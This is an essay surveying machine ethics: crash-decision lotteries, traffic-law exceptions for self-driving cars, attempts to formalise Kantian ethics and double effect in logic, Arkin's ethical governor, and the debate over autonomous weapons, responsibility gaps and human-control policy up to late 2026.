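The business ethicist Tobey Scharding starts from respect for humanity instead of involvement. In *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, Scharding (2020) argues that killing a smaller group to spare a larger one solely because of the numbers disrespects the humanity of the people in the smaller group. In an early draft, Scharding describes an algorithm that divides the risk among everyone exposed to it, so the car will probably, but not automatically, kill fewer people.

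A weighted lottery is one way to do this. If a car must hit either one person or five, it could pick one of the six at random and spare that person's group. It would then hit the single person in five cases out of six. In 600 such crashes, it would kill one person 500 times and five people 100 times, for a total of 1,000 deaths. A car that always hit the single person would kill 600.

The lottery gives the single person a real chance of being saved, which she never gets from a car that always saves the greater number. It is less clear that such a car disrespects her. Unlike the surgeon with his patient, the car doesn't use her to save the others, and it gives her life the same weight as each of theirs. Foot's doctor doesn't seem to insult the sixth patient by giving the drug to the other five without drawing lots. The lottery's 400 extra deaths are a serious objection to it, and the engineers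 would have to explain to the families of five people why the car didn't save those five when it could have. Scharding's algorithm also needs a rule about who is exposed to the risk. Without one, the car could include a safe bystander in the lottery merely because it was able to hit her.

### When may a car break traffic law?

Traffic law gives designers an existing set of written duties, but obeying them can cause harm. Under British law, for example, a court may not convict a driver who proves that she drove onto the pavement to save a life or meet a similar emergency. The European expert group recommended careful thought about when self-driving cars might also break the rules. Three of its members later co-wrote *Ethics of automated vehicles*, which examines the findings of a British public consultation on the question.

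Most of those who responded about the pavement would let a car mount it as a last resort to avoid a collision, but only about a third would let it do so just to keep traffic moving. Respondents also disagreed about speeding. Some would let a car exceed the limit for five or ten seconds to finish overtaking before meeting oncoming traffic. Others replied that a car that needs to speed should never have started to overtake, and that any tolerance would become the new limit.

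Ross's theory suits these cases better than an absolute duty to obey the law, because it lets a duty to save someone outweigh a duty to keep off the pavement. Human drivers manage without a formula for weighing the two, partly because police rarely see minor breaches and don't prosecute every one they see, whereas a self-driving car records every breach it commits.

Reed and colleagues therefore want elected governments, after public consultation, to define an "ethical goal function" that ranks a car's options with safety first. Besides counting injuries, the function can consider what kind of action the car takes and how people see it. Legislators could therefore include a constraint, such as extra weight for risks to uninvolved people. Without it, a ban on driving on the pavement would protect a bystander only if breaking the ban didn't reduce total harm.

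People also rely on traffic rules. The bystander feels safe on the pavement because cars don't drive there, so a car that mounts it endangers someone the rule is meant to protect. Crossing a solid line on an empty road wrongs nobody in that way. Predictability matters for safety too. In a 2021 study, Goodall found that other vehicles struck self-driving cars from behind 4.8 times as often as they struck human-driven ones, probably in part because of where the self-driving cars stopped.

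For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 specialists about such a case. A car carrying a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a slow cyclist, and a solid double line forbids crossing into the empty oncoming lane. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about obeying the rule. Legislators can sometimes write that flexibility into the rule. In Britain, a driver may cross a solid white line to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less if the road is clear.

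German law deals with the remaining cases by involving a person. If a car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal-risk state, usually by stopping, and may then suggest a manoeuvre for a human supervisor to approve or reject. This works well when a parked lorry blocks the lane, but if a pedestrian steps out a second ahead of the car, there is no time to ask, and the car has to follow the priorities its makers gave it.

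## Can a moral theory be written as code?

If a car has to follow its makers' priorities, the makers must state them in a form a computer can apply. Some crash programs reduce Kant's ethics to an instruction to stay on course. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to do better by translating a moral theory into axioms, a kind of adaptation that lets a program derive verdicts on particular acts.

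### The universal-law test

Kant's universal-law test looks like a promising place to start, because it checks a principle for consistency instead of predicting consequences. Thomas Powers proposed automating it in "Prospects for a Kantian Machine" (2006) and suggested three kinds of logic that might work. Lindner and Bentzen point out in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) that he didn't develop the details or write a program.

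*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) presents a program that tests maxims, the principles on which people act. Each maxim is entered in three parts: in circumstances C, do act A to achieve goal G. The program checks whether the goal would still come about if everyone adopted the maxim. If it wouldn't, the maxim defeats itself and the program classifies it as prohibited. The program adds about 100 lines of code to an existing library and runs in Isabelle, software that finds and checks logical proofs.

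Singh gave the theorem prover Isabelle the premise that nobody would believe a certain falsehood if everybody told it, and Isabelle proved that lying is wrong and joking isn't. Only lying would defeat itself if everybody did it, because a liar needs to be believed and a joker doesn't. Singh's program also passed all eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, such as never producing contradictory duties, while a formalisation from 1976 passed two. But Singh wrote the tests and used them to develop the program, so the results are not independent evidence that it is faithful to Kant.

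Whether a maxim passes can depend on how someone words its goal, even when the car behaves identically. In the earlier example of selfish settings, each person's yearly risk of death is 10 in a million if every car minimises harm and 14 in a million if every car is selfish. Suppose a passenger chooses the selfish setting to get her risk below 10. Her maxim fails, because her risk is 14 once everyone does the same. If her goal is instead to be safer than the impartial setting would make her, her maxim passes, because in a world of selfish cars her risk would rise to 16 if she alone switched to the impartial setting.

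People can also add details to a maxim until it passes. In Singh's example, a man resolves to lie for money whenever his name is John Doe. Few people share his name, so lenders would keep trusting borrowers even if everyone adopted his maxim. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, leaves circumstances out of maxims because of this problem. But a driver's maxim needs them, since crossing a solid line to pass a cyclist is far more dangerous when a lorry is coming. Engineers could instead include an empty oncoming lane in the description of the act, but people can tailor that description too. Olson also concedes that murder might pass if someone described it too vaguely, as destroying a collection of cells.

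Olson gives formal proofs that it is wrong to make false promises, to murder a rival for a job, or to never help anyone. Each proof needs background facts, some of which are crude. The proof about promises assumes that a single false promise would make people stop believing promises. Powers had already noticed that the practice of promising survives occasional lies, which is hard to express in a logic whose only quantities are "all" and "some".

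Olson's logic permits any maxim that produces no contradiction, so missing facts are more dangerous than crude ones. The proof against murder relies on the premise that killing a rival for a job won't secure it if someone else then kills the murderer. Without that premise there is no contradiction, so the logic permits the murder.

Neither system can turn a real situation into a maxim. Singh imagines a drone that could bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. Somebody has to decide whether the maxim mentions the hospital. A language model could now draft the maxim from a description of the scene, but its draft would then determine which facts count as morally relevant. The theorem prover would guarantee only that the verdict follows from the model's wording.

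### Using people as means

Lindner and Bentzen formalise Kant's other test, which forbids treating people merely as means. Their program needs as input the available acts, what each act causes, whom the effects help or harm, and the agent's goals. It counts a person as an end if at least one goal helps her and none harms her. An act is permissible only if everyone it treats as a means also counts as an end.

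Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions of treating someone as a means. Under the narrow one, something that affects the person must help to bring about the goal. Under the broad one, it is enough that a direct consequence of the act affects her. The narrow definition permits steering the trolley towards one workman to save five, because his death does nothing to save them. The broad definition forbids it, because the act affects him and none of its goals benefits him. The two definitions would also give opposite results for a car that could save a pedestrian only by mounting the pavement and killing a bystander. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of definition to whoever builds the model, so the program cannot settle whether the car may do this.

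Some of its other verdicts are surprising. If Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia, the program classifies the gift as impermissible, even though it makes everyone happier. Adding Alice's happiness to Bob's goals makes the same gift permissible. That may be a real moral difference in a person, but an engineer can add such a goal to a machine without changing what the machine does.

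The basic test also lets Bob walk past while Alice drowns, because he isn't using her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a rule that the agent should choose the permissible act whose goals benefit the most people. This rule makes Bob rescue her, but choosing by the number of people who benefit is closer to utilitarianism than many Kantians would like.

### Double effect, worked through

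Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote out conditions for when an act may cause harm as a side effect. Let Γ stand for everything the machine knows. Γ ⊢ x means that x follows from Γ, and Γ ⊬ x means that it doesn't. O(x) means that x is obligatory, I(x) that the machine intends x, and b ▷ g that b is a means to g. Each effect has a value μ, which is negative for bad effects. Leaving out the symbols for time, an act α is permissible if:

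1. Γ ⊬ O(not α): the machine's rules don't forbid the act.
2. Σμ(effects that α starts) − Σμ(effects that α ends) > γ: the net benefit exceeds a chosen minimum, γ.
3. Γ ⊢ I(g) for some good effect g: the machine intends at least one good effect.
4. Γ ⊬ I(b) for every bad effect b: it intends no bad effect.
5. Γ ⊢ not (b ▷ g) for every bad effect b and good effect g: no harm is a means to a benefit.

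To check the last condition, the program deletes every statement about the people or things involved in the harm. If the benefit no longer follows, the harm was a means to it.

Suppose an enemy crew in a bunker is about to launch a rocket that will kill five villagers. An autonomous weapon can destroy the launcher, but the blast will kill a farmer in the next field. In a variant, concrete protects the launcher, but if the weapon kills the farmer, the crew will run out to help him and miss the launch. Saving the village is worth 5, the farmer's death is worth −1, and γ is 0.5, the value Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used in their simulations. The example omits any rule against attacking civilians, since such a rule would settle the variant at once.

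| Condition | Strike the launcher | Kill the farmer to draw out the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not forbidden | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Net benefit above 0.5 | Pass (5 − 1 = 4) | Pass (5 − 1 = 4) |
| 3. Intends a good effect | Pass (saving the village) | Pass (saving the village) |
| 4. Intends no bad effect | Pass | Pass |
| 5. Harm is not a means | Pass: without the farmer, the strike still saves the village | Fail: without the farmer, the crew stays inside and launches |

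Govindarajulu and Bringsjord got the same pattern when they simulated two trolley cases. Their program allowed switching the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, but did not allow pushing someone in front of it.

The deletion method gives the wrong answer about ramming Keeling's skidding motorcyclist. If the program deletes every statement about him, nothing is heading for the crowd, so the crowd is still safe. The program would therefore classify his death as a side effect, not a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition far from perfect.

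Checking the conditions also requires access to the machine's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid hitting a person. One of them has learned to like killing dogs, so it fails the conditions even though it makes the same manoeuvre. They conclude that nobody can verify that a system meets the conditions if it reveals only its inputs and outputs. A learned planner that blends candidate paths may have nothing in it that clearly corresponds to an intention.

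Speed is a further obstacle. For the switching case, simulating the act and checking the last condition took about 1.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres. Faster computers and better code could shorten that. The program also has no way to handle uncertainty, which is harder to fix. It can check whether the farmer will die, but it can't determine what to do if he has an 8% chance of dying.

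### The ethical governor

Arkin's ethical governor sits between a weapon's targeting software and its trigger. Arkin and two colleagues described a prototype in 2009. The weapon may fire only if the attack passes a series of checks:

1. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is an enemy vehicle" or "there is a religious building nearby".
2. It compares these statements with prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it refuses permission.
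3. It checks whether the mission's orders positively require an attack on this target. If they don't, it refuses permission.
4. It searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release points for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and their property. The harm it will accept rises with the military importance of the target. If every combination exceeds the limit, it refuses permission.

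In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the software governor blocked the attack because its rules prohibited attacks near cultural property. This showed that software can apply such rules in the right order and block attacks that would break them. The simulation supplied the facts the rules depend on, so it didn't test whether a weapon could detect those facts itself.

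Establishing those facts is the difficult part. A camera may detect a man with a rifle, but he could be a soldier, a farmer guarding his animals or a fighter trying to surrender. The law treats these men differently, and they may differ only in what they have done or are about to do. Unlike Olson's logic, the governor blocks an attack unless there is a positive reason for it. That protects civilians when the program detects that something is missing, but if the software labels a wedding party as a gathering of fighters with high confidence, it never applies the prohibition on attacking civilians.

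Judging proportionality also requires estimates of civilian harm and of the value of destroying the target. Engineers can estimate how far a blast will reach, but the number of deaths also depends on who is indoors. The target's value depends on the rest of the campaign. A vital bridge, for example, may lose its value once the enemy has crossed it. The governor takes as given both the target's importance and how much civilian harm that importance can justify. People therefore make the central moral judgement before the mission, and the governor applies it to circumstances that may have changed.

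### Would a Kantian machine be Kantian?

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that building a Kantian machine would conflict with Kant's own ethics. Kant held that moral agents are free and bind themselves to the moral law through their own reason. A machine that can only follow the rules its makers installed isn't free in this sense, so it isn't a Kantian agent. But if engineers built a machine with the necessary freedom and reason, it would have the dignity of a person, and making it to drive people around or fight their wars would treat it merely as a means.

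Defenders can reply that the machine doesn't have to be a moral agent. A car can conform to duty without acting from duty, as Kant's shopkeeper does when he charges fair prices. This answers Tonkens as long as engineers claim only that the machine's behaviour fits Kant's principles.

The reply is a problem for Olson, who wants machines to do the right thing for the right reasons. Both of Kant's tests assess an act's purpose as well as the physical movement, so someone has to supply a purpose. If the car has none, the natural candidate is the purpose of the company that programmed it. Engineers could then apply the universal-law test to the company's policy before releasing the car, without installing a theorem prover in it.

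### How hard is each theory to compute?

Even if engineers coded a moral theory perfectly, a machine might not be able to apply it in time. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how the computation required grows as moral problems get larger. Suppose a utilitarian machine can perform several acts, each at most once, and the result depends on which acts it performs and in what order. With four possible acts, there are 64 plans to compare. With ten there are nearly 10 million, and with twenty about 6.6 billion billion. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 200 years to compare the plans for twenty acts, even if it already knew the outcome of each one.

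Deontology can require much less computation than utilitarianism. Stenseke cites a 2020 study by Lindner and others in which the time needed to check a plan against duties grew only in proportion to the size of the problem. The corresponding utilitarian check belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. But "do not harm anyone" is quick to apply only once the machine knows which acts would cause harm. The advantage can also disappear when programmers use a richer logic. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that no procedure can settle every question in the logic they use.

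For virtue ethics, Stenseke considers machines that learn from examples. A standard formula gives the number of examples needed to choose among H possible rules, with an error rate of at most ε and a probability δ of failing to achieve it:

n = (1/ε) × ln(H/δ).

With 1,000 possible rules and both ε and δ set at 1%, about 1,150 examples are enough. The formula applies only if one of the rules is correct, later cases resemble the examples and people have labelled the examples correctly. It also doesn't include the time needed to find the rule, which can be enormous.

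Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Useful ones may still be possible, because the results describe how difficult a problem can become in the worst case. A planner that compares 48 paths is far from that worst case, and Stenseke accepts that we may learn little from such results about a particular self-driving car.

Most machines will have to approximate, but for some kinds of prediction, even finding an answer guaranteed to be close to the right one is intractable in general. Engineers can simplify the machine's model of the world, but the simplified model may leave out the cause that matters. Stenseke also points out that if a theory requires impossible calculations, it becomes hard to tell whether a harmful act was a moral wrong or a failure of competence.

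Utilitarians can accept approximation more easily than deontologists, because they can recommend whichever feasible decision procedure has the best results. A plan that achieves 95% of the possible benefit is nearly as good as the best one. But a machine that respects a prohibition on killing in 95% of cases wrongs someone in each of the other 5%. A deontologist who accepts such a machine therefore needs a threshold for how much risk of error is tolerable.

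## Is it wrong to let a weapon choose whom to kill?

Suppose engineers built an autonomous weapon that followed the laws of war as reliably as a good soldier. It would target only enemy combatants, hold its fire when they surrendered, and kill civilians by mistake no more often than the soldier would. No army has shown that it has such a weapon, but imagining one lets us separate objections to unreliable weapons from objections to letting any machine choose whom to kill.

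Many people would still object. In 2019 António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line" (AsiaOne, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). If the weapon does no more harm than a soldier would, a utilitarian has little reason to share this objection, apart from side effects such as making wars more likely. Deontologists have offered several reasons to object.

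### Does it violate human dignity?

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, the legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen and the philosopher Robert Sparrow have each argued that such weapons fail to respect the people they kill. Their arguments differ, but they run roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to kill someone unless a person has recognised her as a human being and judged that there is good enough reason to kill her.
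2. An autonomous weapon only matches sensor readings to a target profile, and cannot recognise anyone as a human being.
3. The commander who launches the weapon doesn't know whom it will kill, so he cannot make that judgement about her either.
4. It is therefore wrong to kill her with an autonomous weapon, even if a soldier could lawfully have shot her.

Heyns stresses that the victim has nobody to plead with. Ulgen uses Kant's humanity test to argue that the weapon treats an enemy soldier as an object to dispose of. In "Robots and Respect" (2016), Sparrow argues that even enemies owe each other respect, which requires some relationship between the person who kills and the person who dies.

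Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, applies the argument to weapons that armies already use. A mortar crew fires at an enemy position and kills a soldier there. The crew never saw him and killed him only because he was a combatant at that position. If the crew had sent an autonomous weapon to attack combatants there instead, they would still have decided that combatants should die, and the weapon would only have determined which ones. Leveringhaus doesn't see why that would be a greater affront to the soldier's dignity.

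One could reply that the mortar crew at least understand death and risk being killed themselves. But NATO's pilots in the 1999 Kosovo war flew at 15,000 feet, bombed the coordinates they were given and never saw their targets. Leveringhaus concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none does.

That conclusion is a little hasty. A mortar shell doesn't classify anyone, so someone could accept artillery and still find it degrading to kill a man because software has put him in a category. But people also kill by category. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, describes American "signature strikes", which target unidentified men whose behaviour fits a pattern associated with militants. Someone who objects on grounds of dignity can condemn those strikes too, but is then objecting to killing by profile, whether a person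 or a machine does the matching.

In "Crimes of Dispassion" (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz also connect autonomous weapons with older forms of systematic killing. They warn that treating people as data makes it easier to kill them methodically, and they point out that many atrocities were methodical rather than frenzied. This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to be humane because they feel no anger. But it is a prediction about how armies would use the weapons, and it doesn't show that a weapon wrongs an enemy soldier by killing him when a good soldier would also have killed him.

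In *An Ethics Framework for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lee doubts that these weapons violate human dignity in any special way, since people have enslaved, raped and tortured one another throughout the history of war. That may be so, but the weapons can still violate dignity even if those acts violate it more severely.

Sparrow identifies a weak point in his argument. It is strongest if the machine does the killing. If soldiers do the killing and the machine is only their tool, then whether they show disrespect depends largely on convention, as it does when someone spits on a corpse. Sparrow thinks this is still enough to justify a ban, but the case for the ban then depends on what people take killing by machine to mean, which could change as they get used to it.

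### The soldier who doesn't shoot

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell didn't shoot an enemy soldier within range because the man was half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands as he ran. The man hadn't surrendered, so the laws of war allowed Orwell to shoot him. An autonomous weapon that followed only those laws might well have fired.

Leveringhaus bases his own objection on the human ability to hold back. Soldiers have often declined to fire at the enemy, even under orders, whereas an autonomous weapon carries out its program once it has found a target. An army that removes people from the moment of attack gives up the chance to reconsider. Leveringhaus argues that pity and mercy can be good reasons not to kill someone even when killing him is permissible, though he doesn't claim that enemy combatants have a right to be spared.

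Because this objection doesn't rest on anyone's rights, other considerations can outweigh it. Suppose human soldiers spare 3 of every 100 enemy soldiers they could lawfully kill, and lose 4 of their own. Replacing them with an equally law-abiding weapon would kill those 3 and save those 4. If killing with such a weapon violated the enemy's dignity, a deontologist would normally refuse to weigh these numbers. Leveringhaus would weigh them, but he would require a large saving in lives before an army replaced its soldiers.

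Engineers could also make the weapon more lenient than the law requires, for example by having it ignore anyone who is undressed or unarmed. That rule would have spared the man with the trousers, but it wouldn't protect someone whom a soldier would pity for a reason the engineers hadn't foreseen.

### Moral judgement and the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two further objections in 2015. The first concerns moral judgement:

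1. Nobody can reduce good moral judgement to a list of rules.
2. A machine can only follow rules.
3. A machine therefore cannot exercise moral judgement as people do.
4. Decisions to kill require moral judgement, so it is wrong to leave them to a machine.

The first premise resembles Aristotle's view of practical wisdom. The second is more doubtful now that machines learn from examples without anyone writing a rule for each kind of case. Purves and his colleagues would reply that moral judgement also requires abilities that no machine could have, such as moral imagination.

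Even if they are right, this objection gives people a reason to doubt that engineers could build the law-abiding weapon. It is less clear what it would show if they succeeded, because the weapon's decisions would then be as good as a soldier's. The second objection is meant to apply even to a machine that always makes the right decision:

1. Anyone who decides to kill must do so for the right reasons.
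2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. It is therefore wrong to let a machine decide to kill.

Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the example that Purves and his colleagues use to support this. A sociopath joins the army of a country defending itself against an invasion. He doesn't enjoy hurting people, but their suffering means nothing to him. He obeys orders, spares civilians and kills many enemy soldiers. Purves and his colleagues hold that anyone troubled by sending this man to war should be equally troubled by sending an autonomous weapon.

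It is hard not to suspect that the soldier in this example will eventually do something terrible. If we assume he won't, civilians are as safe from him as from any other soldier, and a better man would also have killed the enemies he kills. Purves and his colleagues conclude that such killing is morally deficient in at least one respect. An army defending its country might accept that deficiency if it had no better way to stop the invaders.

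An autonomous weapon also differs from the sociopath because it has no motives at all, which makes it more like a bullet than a callous soldier. The person who launches it may have excellent reasons. Dombrovszki suggests that it is enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention, since they bear responsibility under the military chain of command. A commander's reasons apply to the attack as a whole and not to each enemy soldier's death, but the same is true of an officer who orders an artillery barrage.

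### Is there a double standard for cars?

A self-driving car cannot act for moral reasons either, and what it does in a crash can determine who dies. Dombrovszki accuses philosophers of a double standard, saying that they try to solve the ethical problems cars raise, while many of them call for a ban on weapons that raise the same problems.

Purves and his colleagues anticipated the comparison with self-driving cars and tried to find an objection that applies only to weapons. They pointed out that people build cars to make travel safer and weapons to kill, and that cars would rarely make lethal decisions. Dombrovszki replies that combatants are legitimate targets, so a fair comparison should count only civilians killed by accident. He thinks the difference between cars and weapons is then slight.

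That reply misses the point of the sociopath example. The sociopath kills only legitimate targets, so anything wrong with what he does must concern those deaths. The difference in purpose also matters more than Dombrovszki allows. Each death a car causes is a failure of its design, whereas the makers of an anti-personnel weapon intend it to kill. Deontologists who accept double effect can therefore consistently demand the right reasons for a killing without demanding them of a robotaxi.

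This distinguishes autonomous weapons from self-driving cars but not from landmines. A soldier who lays an anti-personnel mine intends it to harm whoever steps on it, and nobody decides when it explodes whether to kill that person. The treaty against these mines is mainly a response to the civilians they kill, often long after a war. A mine that exploded only under enemy combatants and disarmed itself when the fighting stopped would be harder to object to, but someone who insists on the right reasons at the moment of killing has to reject that mine too.

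Purves and his colleagues are less worried about condemning too much. They say it is plausible that no autonomous system could meet the high standard they set for life-and-death decisions. Applying that standard to cars would take robotaxis off the road that have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Dombrovszki finds the same bias in practical objections. Critics doubt that a weapon could tell combatants from civilians, but many of them expect a car to cope with road works, unwritten rules and a police officer directing traffic. In 2021 he thought that neither task was obviously easier and that only experience would show whether the machines made people safer. Robotaxis have since driven hundreds of millions of miles, while weapons have no comparable public record, so the evidence for treating them differently is now better. Enemies also try to deceive weapons, whereas most road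 users want cars to detect them. Dombrovszki answers that everyone in a war has an interest in keeping combatants and civilians distinct, but this isn't true of guerrillas who hide among civilians.

### Who answers for a mistake?

A weapon as reliable as a good soldier would still sometimes kill the wrong people. If a soldier deliberately destroys a village of civilians, a court can try him. In "Killer Robots" (2007), Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon destroys it, there may be nobody whom a court could fairly punish. This is the responsibility gap, a term that the philosopher Andreas Matthias had introduced three years earlier for machines that learn. Sparrow's argument has four steps:

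1. People can fight a war justly only if they can hold someone responsible for wrongful deaths.
2. The programmers cannot predict everything that a learning weapon will do, and the commander cannot control it once it is active.
3. It makes no sense to punish the weapon.
4. Nobody is left to hold responsible, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Dombrovszki explains that it may be unfair to blame the programmers, because they work in large teams whose members rarely understand the whole system. Some may have written software for a self-driving car without knowing that another company would put it into an armoured vehicle.

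Leveringhaus challenges the first step. On one view of killing in war, whether a killing is permissible depends on whether the target has made himself liable to attack, for example by contributing to an unjust threat. If he has, killing him can be permissible even if nobody could be held responsible for it. This argument covers combatants but not the villagers, who weren't liable to attack.

His objection to the second step is more useful. A commander who launches the weapon may be unable to predict that it will attack a particular village, but she knows it may do something unexpected, so she is responsible for exposing people to that danger. Leveringhaus thought in 2022 that using such unpredictable weapons would be reckless almost everywhere except in very remote places.

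He also points out that governments can take responsibility when individuals cannot. After Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage, the United States compensated the people affected, although he had acted outside the chain of command. But an American court also sent Bales to prison for life, so the case doesn't show that compensation would be enough when there is no one to punish.

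Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) argue that a wrongful death may be nobody's fault. If engineers properly build a bridge to survive any flood likely to occur in 500 years and a worse one destroys it, there may be nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller would set a similar limit on the mistakes autonomous weapons may make. Suppose a government allows one wrongful attack in 1,000. If the weapon makes more mistakes than that because of poor workmanship, the manufacturer is to blame. If a commander uses it in a city when it is approved only for the open sea, the commander is to blame. If the limit was too lax, the officials who set it are to blame. A mistake within a reasonable limit is an accident, and nobody deserves punishment for it.

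This answers Sparrow well in principle, but tolerances for weapons are harder to check than tolerances for bridges. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one in 1,000 of a weapon's attacks is wrongful, testers would need about 3,000 test attacks without a wrongful one. The tests would also have to resemble the coming war, in which the enemy will look for situations that nobody tested. And the people at risk from a weapon usually have no say over its tolerance, unlike voters, who can demand stronger bridges.

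Bellaby argues that there is no responsibility gap, because the people behind an autonomous weapon remain fully responsible for what it does. The weapon acts within a framework that people gave it, however much it has learned. He objects to such weapons because they force people to accept blame, and perhaps punishment, for actions they can neither control nor reasonably predict. A machine that could reflect on its instructions and reject them might be responsible for itself, but no army could rely on it. Bellaby therefore opposes arming either kind of machine.

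It seems unfair to punish someone for an attack she could neither control nor predict. Bellaby's view is easier to accept if she is responsible for taking the risk, as Leveringhaus suggests. Suppose two commanders launch identical weapons over similar towns, each with an unjustifiable 5% chance of hitting a clinic. Only one weapon hits a clinic. The commanders were equally reckless, and a court could punish both for the launch. The families of the dead may still want somebody convicted of the killing itself, and that part of the responsibility gap remains.

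Self-driving cars raise the same problem, as Dombrovszki says, but it is less serious in their case. An injured pedestrian can usually seek compensation from the company or its insurer in a local court. A villager whose house a foreign army destroyed rarely has that option, whether or not the weapon was autonomous.

### Moving the duties to people

Leveringhaus distinguishes blaming someone after an attack from making someone responsible beforehand for supervising the weapon. The main adaptation of deontology to autonomous weapons is based on the second kind of responsibility. Its supporters keep most duties the same but shift them to commanders, designers and governments. These agents must keep "meaningful human control", which means understanding and influencing the weapon enough to answer for its attacks. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013.

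In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands both what it can do and her own responsibility for it. A weapon that keeps firing after a tank crew has surrendered fails the first condition. A weapon that sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks may fail the second if nobody told the commander about the problem.

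Neither condition requires somebody to pull a trigger for every shot. Lee notes that just-war ethics has never required continuous control of a weapon; a gunner, for example, cannot call back a shell. But control before launch may not be enough if a weapon stays active for a long time. Leveringhaus asks how a navy would regain control of an autonomous submarine on the high seas. If the war ended and the navy couldn't reach the submarine, it might keep searching for targets, even if its commander had planned the mission carefully.

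According to the ICRC, when the commander judges possible strikes in advance, she has to consider the whole area and the whole time the weapon is active, and allow for foreseeable changes such as civilians returning to a village.

She can do this only if the area is small and the time is short. Suppose a tractor that could fool the weapon's sensors appears in each square kilometre once every 1,000 hours on average. A weapon that searches two square kilometres for 20 minutes would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of encountering one. A weapon that searches 200 square kilometres for 12 hours would encounter an average of 2.4 tractors. The ICRC therefore wants limits on the area, duration and scale of an operation, and would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. It also wants a human supervisor who can intervene in time and deactivate the weapon.

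These duties would make mistakes less likely and give someone responsibility for preventing them. But they don't satisfy the dignity argument, because the commander still wouldn't recognise each victim as a person. Anyone who accepts that argument must require a person to decide on each killing. Just-war theorists had little reason to state such a duty when people aimed most weapons themselves, so adding it would change the theory's content as well as the agents it applies to.

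### American policy and the Red Cross proposal

American policy sets a weaker requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Bain cited. It comes from a directive that the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated in January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

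The differences between the 2023 directive and the Red Cross proposal are large:

| | US directive, 2023 | ICRC proposal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate levels of judgement over the use of force | Judgement and control, including supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon |
| Weapons that target people | No general ban | Banned |
| Permitted targets | Any lawful target | Only objects that are military by nature |
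| Mines | Outside the directive | Simple autonomous weapons |

A commentary in War on the Rocks explains that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It defends the emphasis on judgement by arguing that the important human decision comes before launch, and that many conventional weapons also have no continuous oversight afterwards. The directive still requires a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions.

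The word "appropriate" lets the human role vary with the danger. A ship's crew may need to do little more than switch on a missile interceptor in an empty sea, while a weapon searching near a town needs much closer attention. But the word also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a commander used too little judgement. The American approach fits the view that a commander can supply the right reasons for a whole attack, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks a person must judge each victim.

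Congress may put the phrase into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included it in a draft defence bill in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Bill text from the U.S. Senate (2026) would require "continuous and rigorous human oversight" and make it policy to use autonomy as much as is practicable. The military is also reorganising to use more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on plans for a new command that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had proposed two months earlier.

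The ICRC would ban any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned those mines. In its August 2026 paper, it argues that an autonomous weapon of this kind would almost always risk attacking people who were wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police forces could adopt these weapons and that armed groups could acquire or modify them. People can accept these reasons without agreeing on what dignity requires. The first reason would not apply to a weapon that recognised surrender as well as a good soldier does, but the danger of misuse would remain.

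The draft that UN experts discussed in August required human judgement and control, but the ICRC complained that it didn't ban weapons that target people. The draft had also dropped an earlier provision restricting targets to objects that are military by nature.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which these talks take place, has 128 member states and works by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The legal news site Jurist attributes this to opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding agreement, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiating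 one or were open to it.
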